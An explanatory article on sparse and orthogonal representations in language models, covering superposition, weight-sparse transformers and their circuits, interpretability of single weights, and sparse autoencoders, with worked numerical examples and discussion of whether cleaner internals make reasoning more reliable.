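# Sparse and orthogonal representations in language models, and what they do for reasoning

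## What a clean representation is, and why it might help reasoning

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The procedures it uses to answer a question or work out a sum are learned during training rather than written by people, and they are stored in millions or billions of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover these procedures from the network's internal computation. The main difficulty is that the parts of an ordinary model rarely correspond to single recognizable ideas. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text.

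Some researchers try to prevent or undo this mixing by training or modifying models so that each part has few connections, few parts are active at once, or the internal directions representing different properties do not overlap. They usually do this to make the model easier to understand, since a person can follow a small mechanism with well-separated parts more easily than a tangled one. Another hope, which needs separate evidence, is that such a model would also reason more reliably because its parts would interfere less with one another.

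### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. At each token, a transformer keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write a standard layer as two additions, here with *h* for the residual stream as it enters the layer and with normalization steps left out:

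*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier components have added, so a researcher can remove one contribution and see what changes.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at every position. For each position, the head weights the other positions by how well their keys match that position's query, then adds the weighted average of their values to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds back. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive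 numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

The word "sparse" can describe a model's weights or its activations. The weights are the entries of the model's matrices, which stay the same for every input once training ends. The activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights for a particular input.

There is more reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful than individual entries of the residual stream, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Nothing comparable singles out the entries of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can rotate such a representation, rotate the surrounding weights to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. So there is no general reason to expect the stream to represent something in a single entry rather than along a direction that combines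 all the entries.

### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input or context that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "someone is giving something away". Researchers usually model it as a direction in the activations. In the linear picture that Elhage and colleagues use, the activation vector is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A later layer can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. The linear picture is an approximation. Barez and colleagues cite successful steering and readout along single directions as evidence for it, but they also cite several representations that no single direction describes well.

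A space of *d* dimensions holds at most *d* directions at right angles to each other. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *d*, as *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A model can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, the unwanted effect of one active feature on the readout of another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies interference with a nonzero dot product between two feature directions and treats positive values as the harmful kind, because an active feature then makes an inactive one look active.

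A small example shows how little interference there can be when features share dimensions. Three features have directions that are arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues give this as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions. The dot product of any two of the arrows is −0.5. In this example, each active feature has strength 1, and a ReLU after the readout sets negative values to zero.

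| Active features | Readouts of features 1, 2, 3 | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the other two readouts are negative, so the threshold removes them and feature 1 is recovered exactly. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each reduces the other's readout to half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and the result is the same as if no feature were active.

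How much this matters depends on how often the features coincide. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then feature 1 is active alone about 98% of the times it is active. That share falls to 25% if each is active on half of all inputs. So when features are rare, the model can fit a third one into two dimensions with only an occasional weak reading.

Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in small networks trained to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, a network with five features and two dimensions represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them at overlapping angles. Networks without the ReLU never did this, because they had no threshold to filter out the interference.

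The half-strength readings in the table can be corrected by subtracting the smallest of the three readouts from each of them and multiplying by two thirds. With features 1 and 2 active, this turns 0.5, 0.5, −1 into the correct 1, 1, 0, and the same rule works whenever at least one feature is absent. What can be recovered therefore depends on the decoder as well as the representation, and the simple threshold was too weak. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, include this dependence in their definition. They say features are in superposition if their directions overlap and one decoder from a stated class can read each of them back to a stated accuracy. The class makes a large difference. For two features stored in a single dimension, a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all of the variation in both as they become rarer, while the best purely linear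 decoder recovers half. In theoretical models with many features, a linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number active at once. For the best nonlinear methods, the required width grows roughly in proportion to that number.

Whether a model confuses two features therefore depends on how the next layer reads them and whether they ever occur together, as well as on the angle between them. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that tended to occur together got directions at right angles where there was room, and most of the overlap was between features that never occurred together. Overlap between related features may even be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues (2026) find that words that occur together can reinforce one another's readouts in a network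 trained to compress word lists from internet text. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* traces a similar idea to work from 1986, in which overlapping representations of related things let a network extend what it learns about one to the others.

### Three meanings of "clean"

People who call a model's internals clean or disentangled may mean any of three properties, and a model can have any one of them without the other two. Activation sparsity means only a few features or neurons are active on any one input. Weight sparsity means most of the model's parameters are exactly zero, so each neuron has few connections. Orthogonality means feature directions are at right angles, so changing one feature doesn't change the readout of the others.

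Activation sparsity does not make features orthogonal. The three arrows in the plane overlap no matter how rarely their features are active, and that rarity makes the overlap worthwhile. Activation sparsity also does not require sparse weights. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks, so most of their neurons are inactive on a given token. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) still class these models as weight-dense because almost all of their weights are nonzero.

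Weight sparsity does not guarantee sparse activations. A neuron with a single incoming connection is always active if its input is. Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers with as few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, imposed activation sparsity as a separate and much milder constraint, with 1 in 4 activations nonzero. They found that sparser weights went along with sparser activity in the residual stream, but this is a tendency of training, not a logical consequence. Features written with sparse weights can also overlap. Suppose one feature writes equally to entries 1 and 2 of a stream of a thousand entries, and another writes equally to entries 1 and 3. Each uses two weights out of a thousand, but their directions are 60 degrees apart instead of 90.

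Orthogonality requires neither kind of sparsity. In four dimensions, the directions (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) are all at right angles to each other. None of them contains a zero, so the weights that write them are dense. Because the directions are orthogonal, all four features can be active at once without interference.

The same four directions show how superposition differs from polysemanticity, which is often confused with it. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. If the four entries are neurons, each is polysemantic because it changes with all four features. But there is no superposition, since there are only as many features as dimensions and their directions don't overlap. A rotation would line the features up with the neurons again. For this reason, Shi and colleagues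 define superposition by feature directions rather than neurons.

Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons that no rotation could make monosemantic. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the limit of activation sparsity. This rules out superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a calculation involving one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each has a different correct next token. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token.

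If the neuron is on for A alone, the model predicts A perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average penalty is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes A and B. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes of architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. A count of polysemantic neurons is therefore a poor measure of overlap, and removing overlap does not necessarily produce readable neurons. Partial success is still possible. In the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, some of the parts they examined were exactly monosemantic across the training text and others were not.

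### Four possible gains

How a cleaner model might be useful is a separate question from what makes it clean. Take a word problem in which Maya has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5, leaving 31. Suppose researchers have found a feature inside a model that they label "something is given away", and they take it to be part of the circuit (the set of parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour) that does the subtraction.

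Legibility is how easily a person or a tool can identify what a part or circuit does. The feature is legible if its label fits, meaning that it is active on "gives away", "loses" and "spends", and inactive on "buys".

A described circuit is faithful if it is the computation the model actually uses. The standard test is ablation, which removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the feature does what the researchers think, ablating it should make the model skip the subtraction and answer 36. If the model still answers 31, the label may correctly describe what the feature responds to but not where the answer comes from. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often check whether people find an explanation understandable but pay less attention to whether it is true of the model, a habit that rewards persuasive explanations.

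Control means that changing one feature changes the intended behaviour and nothing else. Switching the feature from "given away" to "received" should change the answer to 41 while leaving the multiplication intact and the sentence grammatical. Faithfulness does not guarantee control. Barez and colleagues note that a researcher may correctly identify a mechanism and still fail to steer the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate for the change.

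Reliability is whether the model keeps answering correctly when inputs are longer, reworded, newly combined or contain distractions. A reliable model still gets 31 when the problem adds that two of the boxes are blue, or mentions the gift before the boxes. Unlike the other three, reliability depends only on the model's answers, so one can measure it without examining the model's internals. A model may be reliable even if nobody can read it, and being readable doesn't make it reliable, because the procedure it follows may be bad.

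### The argument from clean parts to reliable reasoning

The case for expecting better reasoning from cleaner internals, and not just better explanations of it, rests on five premises:

1. The features of dense models (ordinarily trained ones, with almost all weights nonzero) overlap.
2. This overlap causes reasoning errors.
3. Training can remove the overlap at an acceptable cost in capability.
4. The clean parts that researchers find are the ones that the model uses.
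5. A model with clean parts learns better procedures.

The claim that features overlap is the most widely accepted, but it is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can have other causes. They add that methods for extracting interpretable features from a model can find such features even where there is no superposition.

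The argument that clean representations help reasoning depends mainly on the claim that overlap causes errors. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this claim most explicitly in *Adversarial Concept Search*. They accept the mathematical result that overlapping features can be recovered exactly when few are active and there is no noise, but they argue that real models are noisy, and that under noise the possible recovery error grows with the similarity of the directions. A model should then be more likely to fail on a question that combines two concepts with similar directions than on one whose concepts are nearly orthogonal. They report such a pattern in several tasks, though angles and failures could also be correlated because a model has learned both concepts poorly.

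Reasoning often requires several features to be active at the same time. The pencil problem, for example, requires features for the boxes, the number in each and the gift. The middle row of the table shows this case, where the simple threshold gives the wrong strengths. If the model's later layers read features in a similarly crude way, errors will appear first when several features are active together. If the layers use something closer to the subtract-and-rescale rule, or if training has already put features that occur together at right angles, the overlap may do no harm in these cases.

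How much loss is acceptable is partly a matter of judgement. Gao and colleagues found that making weights sparser at a fixed model size lowers capability, that larger models improve this tradeoff, and that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains a challenge. In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues could reduce superposition by training on deliberately misleading inputs, but eliminating it required unreasonably large perturbations, 80% of the size of the input. The kind of cleanliness that training produces also matters, because the errors described in the second premise come from overlap, which neither sparse weights nor sparse activations necessarily remove.

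The fourth premise, about faithfulness, matters most when researchers extract the clean parts from an existing dense model. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Shi and colleagues cite a worrying result in which autoencoders whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. If the clean parts exist only in the researcher's description of the model, their cleanliness is not evidence of how the model reasons.

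Even if the first four premises hold, they show only that a model runs its procedures with less interference. The fifth premise addresses whether those procedures are any good, but it has little theory behind it. An example from Gao and colleagues shows why it needs its own evidence. Their weight-sparse model determines how to close a list in Python code by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The circuit is small enough to read in full, and ablation indicates that the model relies on it. But the averaged signal shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake.

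## How a transformer is trained with sparse weights

The most direct way to make a model's internals easier to understand is to forbid most of its connections during training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the main work on this in November 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted it for 2026. Each neuron in a dense model can read every entry of the residual stream, so training puts little pressure on the model to keep a concept in one place. A neuron with only a few dozen connections cannot piece together a concept spread across hundreds of entries. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), presents the approach as a bet that a network with many more neurons, each with far fewer connections, will be simpler to understand.

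### Training with most weights at zero

The models follow the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries. Gao and colleagues trained them only on Python code, which they generated with larger OpenAI models. About 10 billion tokens came from simple, repetitive programs, and another 25 billion came from code closer to ordinary Python.

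At each training step, a standard optimizer, AdamW, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the next-token loss. The procedure then keeps a fixed share of each matrix's entries, those largest in absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix may keep two entries and the update leaves 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the last two become zero. The optimizer still computes an update for every weight, including those set to zero, so a useful connection can grow back and replace a weaker one.

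The model starts dense, and the share of weights it may keep falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues scaled up the learning rate (the size of each update) as the share fell, and found that the gradual schedule brought no benefit without this scaling.

The limit applies to the attention and MLP weights, the biases, and the matrices that turn tokens into vectors. The one exception is a dense table that adjusts the next-token scores based only on the latest token. The table stores which tokens commonly follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to, and its meaning is obvious to a reader.

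The model also keeps only the largest quarter of activation values wherever a layer reads, computes or writes, a milder limit than the one on weights. Some activation sparsity improved the balance between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

### Cutting the model down to one task

Even a very sparse model has too many connections to examine all at once, so Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks and looked for the part of the model that performs each one. In every task, the model chooses between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with the correct quote mark, single or double. Others are to predict whether a line needs a colon, or whether a file should be opened for reading or writing, based on its name.

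The circuits consist of nodes and edges. A node is the smallest unit in the model: one neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value, or one entry of the residual stream at the point where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

To find a circuit, the researchers attach an on/off switch, or mask, to every node. Turning a node off freezes it at its average activation over the pretraining text (mean ablation), so it carries no information about the current prompt. A training procedure then adjusts the switches to minimize a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. Because a hard switch has no useful gradient, the procedure computes updates using the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

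The search returns the smallest set of nodes it can find that reaches a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the correct token. The same set has to work for every prompt in the task and at every position. Before measuring the loss, the procedure rescales and shifts the pruned model's output scores because they are often badly calibrated. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this correction is justified in general.

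The choice of mean ablation affects what the search can find. A common alternative, activation patching, replaces a node's activation with its value on a paired prompt that has the other answer. In one task, the model must determine whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching would leave the activations that carry the name unchanged, so it would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Gao and colleagues found that patching gave better scores more easily but produced less complete circuits.

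### Smaller circuits, at a price in capability

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with comparable pretraining loss, and the gap held across a range of target losses. Part of the gap arises because circuit size is measured mainly by the number of edges. In a dense model, every retained neuron connects to every retained entry it could read, so a dense circuit has more edges even with the same number of nodes. Anyone following the computation still has to account for those extra edges.

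Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuits were sufficient and necessary for the task. A circuit is sufficient if the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit is frozen, and the search guarantees this up to the target loss. It is necessary if the model fails the task when only the circuit is frozen. Freezing the few nodes in the circuits severely damaged performance, so the model depends on them. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but presented evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the model's true computation.

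Sparser weights shrink the circuits but also make the model less capable. Widening the model eases this tradeoff. A model with more neurons but the same number of nonzero weights predicted text better and had smaller circuits. Each neuron in the wider model has fewer connections, and the nonzero weights can go in more places.

Training on more text, by contrast, lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. A model may therefore become harder to interpret as it improves, even if its number of connections stays the same.

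### The string-closing circuit

Circuit size is only a stand-in for legibility, so Gao and colleagues also studied three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about one researcher-day on each. The clearest result is the circuit for closing a string, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and likewise for single quotes. The model sees a string that opened some tokens earlier and has to choose the matching quote. The circuit does this in four steps:

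1. The vectors for the two kinds of opening quote write to different entries of the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these entries into two signals. One is positive for either kind of quote and acts as a quote detector. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote, so it records the type.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the position where the detector is high, which is the opening quote.
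4. The head copies the type from that position to the last token. A positive value raises the score of the closing double quote, and a negative value raises the score of the single quote.

Suppose the type signal is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for every other token, and the head puts 90% of its attention on the opening quote. The head then writes 0.9 or −0.9 at the last position. The words inside the string have little effect on this output because the detector's value is low on them.

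Most of this computation happens in four components: the two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel. Together they have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may matter for other behaviour, so explaining how the model does this task doesn't fully explain the components. Gao and colleagues still think 41 edges are few enough that someone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. One node, which they picked for its clarity, also kept its meaning on all kinds of pretraining text. Its activation was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere.

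### The variable-type circuit

Another task requires the model to track a variable's type. The code defines `current` as either an empty set or an empty string. When `current` appears again later, the model must continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

The model uses two attention heads to find the type of `current`. The token that follows the name in the definition shows its type, so searching for the earlier mention of the name would not be enough. When the variable is defined, a head in layer 4 copies the name `current` into the position of the set or string token. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 searches for that name, finds the copy, and retrieves the type stored at the same position.

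The description of the variable-type circuit covers seven attention channels with 100 edges to the rest of the network, compared with 41 edges for the string circuit. The circuit for counting nested brackets has 283 edges, plus more than a thousand on parts the researchers left out of their description. Gao and colleagues call their account of the variable-type circuit partial, and say that both it and the bracket-counting circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task.

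None of the 20 tasks tests multi-step reasoning. The variable-type circuit takes two steps inside the network, but the result is still one choice between two tokens. The model does not have to write down an intermediate answer and build on it, or decide which facts in a problem matter. The comparison between sparse and dense models matches them on pretraining loss and measures the size of their circuits, not how often they make mistakes. The results are therefore evidence about legibility, with some support for faithfulness from the ablations, but they do not show that sparse weights make a model more reliable.

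### Whether single weights can be explained

A circuit explains what a set of weights does on one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters across text resembling the whole training distribution.

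One method sets a single weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A separate language model then reads the most affected passages and proposes up to 100 short Python functions, each of which picks out positions in a text. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, one of these functions picks out the tokens "import" and "from".

To test a description, the researchers remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only at the positions that the description picks out. The recovery is the share of the damage that this repairs:

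recovery = 1 − (*L*described − *L*intact) / (*L*removed − *L*intact)

Here *L* is the model's next-token loss with the weight restored at the described positions, left intact, or removed everywhere. The inverse is the recovery when the weight is restored only at the other positions. A good description has high recovery and a low inverse, so its score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. For example, suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight intact and 2.010 with it removed. If restoring the weight at the described positions gives 2.001, and restoring it everywhere else gives 2.008, the recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. A weight passes if its description scores at least 0.75. The description may apply to at most half of all positions, which excludes uninformative descriptions such as "every token".

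Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied this test to samples of nonzero MLP weights from four models. Two were Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on varied text. Drori trained the other two on simple stories, using the same architecture for both but making one sparse and one dense. The table gives the share of weights that passed. The last column is the strictest because it counts a weight only if its average score over ten unseen slices of text is reliably high.

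| Model | Text used to write the description | One unseen slice | Ten unseen slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference version of the study, gives higher figures, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the column for one unseen slice. Repeated testing lowers all the rates. It removes most of the apparent successes in dense models, but a substantial number remain in sparse ones.

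Drori's pair of models gives the fairest comparison because the architecture and the text are the same, but each weight still does less in the dense model. About 2% of the sparse model's weights are nonzero, so the dense model has roughly 50 times as many nonzero weights, and removing any one of them usually has a tiny effect that is hard to describe. Among the weights with large effects, about a quarter in the sparse models had robust descriptions, while the dense models had few such weights. This supports the claim that weight sparsity concentrates a model's computation in fewer connections that are easier to identify. However, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still have no robust description.

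Changing the language model that writes the descriptions moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the four models stayed in the same order. The form of the description also affects the scores. One weight connected with string closing scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, because the same quote mark can open or close a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the function could look back eight tokens. Some weights that failed may therefore have a simple role that needs a richer language to express.

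Even a successful description covers only when a weight matters. For example, we can know that a weight affects predictions at "import" without knowing which predictions it raises or how it works with other weights. Most successful descriptions are also about single tokens or their immediate neighbours.

### What sparse training costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of comparable capability. If a dense model took one day to train, its sparse counterpart would take between three months and almost three years on the same hardware.

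Much of the inefficiency of training with sparse weights comes from how graphics processors multiply matrices. Their fastest circuits work on solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in these models are scattered irregularly. On Nvidia's H100 processor, the block circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, against roughly 60 trillion for the general-purpose circuits that could skip the zeros. Training also takes extra computation because the optimizer computes updates for all the weights to determine which ones to keep. Many neurons also never become active, which wastes capacity.

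Better software could close part of the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that hardware designed for scattered weights could not match hardware designed for solid blocks, because it would need extra wiring to route each weight separately. They do not expect anyone to train frontier models this way. In a forum summary of the work, they say their main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

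Reaching that size would require progress on legibility as well as training efficiency, because models are hard to keep legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. In circuits for the more complex tasks, some concepts are spread over several nodes that also have other functions, although much less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that their models may still be too narrow, with thousands of dimensions where sparse autoencoders may have millions. A node's activation strength can also matter, so an explanation may need to cover how active the node is as well as when it is active.

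Complex behaviour may also need very large circuits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, asked in response to the forum summary how the method would extend to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect explanations this detailed to be extremely large for complex behaviour in capable models, and think people might need automated tools to understand them. They also allow that some complex tasks may have no simple description.

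### Bridges to an existing dense model

Because sparse models take so much compute to train, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to study an existing dense model. They train the sparse model with bridges connecting it to the dense one. Each attention block and MLP has a bridge at its input, with an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that translates them back.

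The sparse model learns to predict text, but its training has three additional goals. The first is to translate activations accurately between the sparse model and the original dense model, in both directions. The other two use hybrid runs, in which one model processes the input up to some layer, a bridge translates the activations, and the other model finishes the computation. Both goals push the hybrid's output closer to the dense model's, one for hybrids that start with the dense model and the other for hybrids that start with the sparse model. Each hybrid switches models only once, because the number of possible mixtures doubles with every layer.

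A researcher can then find a node in the readable sparse model, work out how its activation would differ on another input, and translate that difference into a change in the dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this twice, using four-layer dense and sparse models.

The first test used the string-closing task. The researchers gave the dense model a double-quoted string and shifted the sparse model's node for quote type towards its value for a single-quoted string. Translated through the bridge, this change steeply increased the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote.

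The second test used lines ending in "True". In Python, `while True` needs a colon after it and `return True` needs a new line. One node in the sparse model was strongly negative throughout lines that begin with words such as "if" and "while" and so end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model a line ending in `return True` and pushed this node towards its value for `while True`. This made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

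These results suggest that a sparse model can help locate a usable direction in a dense one. The evidence of control is preliminary, because the researchers chose both nodes by hand and tested whether the intended answer became more likely, not whether other behaviour stayed the same. The tests provide less evidence about whether the two models compute the answer in the same way. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to have high losses on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts, but models using different procedures could also have high losses on the same tokens.

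### Attempts to scale the method or make it cheaper

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list the compute required and the limit on model size as open problems. Several projects from 2026 try to get some of the benefits with milder constraints or without training a sparse model from scratch.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, used weight-sparse training on models with about 416 million parameters, setting between 25% and 90% of the weights to zero. At 90%, about 42 million weights remain nonzero. The models learned short synthetic proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. With 75% of the weights at zero, accuracy stayed high on the original narrow training data but fell when the researchers trained on proofs in a wider range of formats. Some of the problems combine several proof rules, which brings them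 closer to reasoning than the Python tasks, but the model still only has to produce the next command in the proof. Weight-sparse training is thus possible for larger models at modest sparsity and on a narrow subject, but this is still far from a general language model with 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero.

Another option is to leave the weights dense and make the activations very sparse, which avoids the scattered matrices. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories and allowed only a few MLP neurons to be active at each token, 8 of the 8,192 in each layer of their main model. They had a language model describe what activates a neuron and use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss,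 where guessing would give 50%. Predictions for a dense model as wide as the sparse one were right 66.7% of the time, so the extra width does not explain most of the gain.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach the same loss, though few are active at once. Korznikov and colleagues reproduced most of the predictions they sampled using small circuits, with a median of 12 neurons. These circuits are less general than those of Gao and colleagues, because each covers a single prompt and the connections between the neurons remain dense.

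Removing weights from a finished dense model, which would take even less compute, does not seem to have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) finds that pruning vision transformers, which process images, does not give them simpler circuits. The paper suggests that sparse training can organize the computation around the few available connections, while pruning only removes weights from a computation already organized around dense connections. It does not test this explanation by training the same architecture with sparse weights from the start.

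Rewriting the dense weights looks more promising than deleting them. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices. This creates intermediate units that each read from a few inputs and write to a few outputs. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 model, the errors added up and the loss was 3.90. Training the nonzero values further lowered the loss to 3.44. They also trained a model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, and it reached 3.45.

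The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.88 billion used to train the sparse model from scratch. That figure leaves out the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, so conversion needs less data only when a dense model is already available. The models compared were also much less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues, with about 68% of their weights at zero. At that level, the two models' circuits were broadly similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit hardly affected the performance of the model trained from scratch, while the converted model still depended on its circuits. Yan and colleagues also tested single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, but have not converted a whole model of that size.

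*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training a dense model so that its attention becomes sparse. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits overlap with the original ones by about 40–50%. The paper describes this difference as expected, because the method aims to reorganize the computation into a simpler form rather than preserve it. The new circuits therefore show how the retrained model works, but only partly how the original one did.

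## How sparse parts are extracted from dense models

Training a sparse model from scratch takes a lot of compute and produces a different model from the one people use. Many researchers therefore start with an existing dense model and look for a sparse description of it. Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one point in the model, transcoders describe the computation inside an MLP, and parameter decomposition describes the weights. These methods leave the original model unchanged, so they cannot by themselves make its answers more reliable, but they may offer legibility, faithfulness and control. Sparse-attention post-training, by contrast, retrains the model until most of the connections between tokens are gone.

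### Sparse autoencoders

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers run the dense model on a large body of text and record its activations at one point, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. They then train the autoencoder to reproduce these activations, each one from only a few features. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of earlier research on sparse coding.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out the common TopK version. For an activation vector *x* with *d* entries and a dictionary of *m* features, where *m* is much larger than *d*, the autoencoder computes

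*z* = TopK(*W*enc(*x* − *b*dec) + *b*enc)

*x̂* = *W*dec *z* + *b*dec

and training minimizes the reconstruction loss ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², the squared distance between the original vector and the copy. The encoder matrix *W*enc gives every feature a score. The TopK step keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of the decoder matrix *W*dec are the feature directions, and the decoder adds them up, each multiplied by its score. The two *b* terms are constant offsets that the autoencoder also learns.

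Suppose the stream has three entries and the dictionary has four features with directions A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0), C = (0, 0, 1) and D = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero, *k* is 2, and the encoder scores each feature by its dot product with the input. For *x* = (3, 1, 0.2), the scores are 3, 1, 0.2 and 0.76. TopK keeps A and B, the decoder returns (3, 1, 0), and the loss is 0.2² = 0.04. D gets a fairly high score only because it overlaps with B and C. Without the TopK step, the decoder would count the same content twice and return about (3, 1.46, 0.81), a worse copy of *x*. Real autoencoders are much larger. Those in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* keep 64 features per token and were trained on 2 to 4 billion tokens.

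Earlier autoencoders, including those of Bricken and colleagues, used a ReLU instead of TopK and added a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores. The penalty keeps most features at zero, but researchers have to tune its strength, and it also shrinks the scores of active features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that TopK gave more accurate copies than ReLU at the same number of active features, and improved more with scale. Some researchers also penalize overlap between the decoder's directions.

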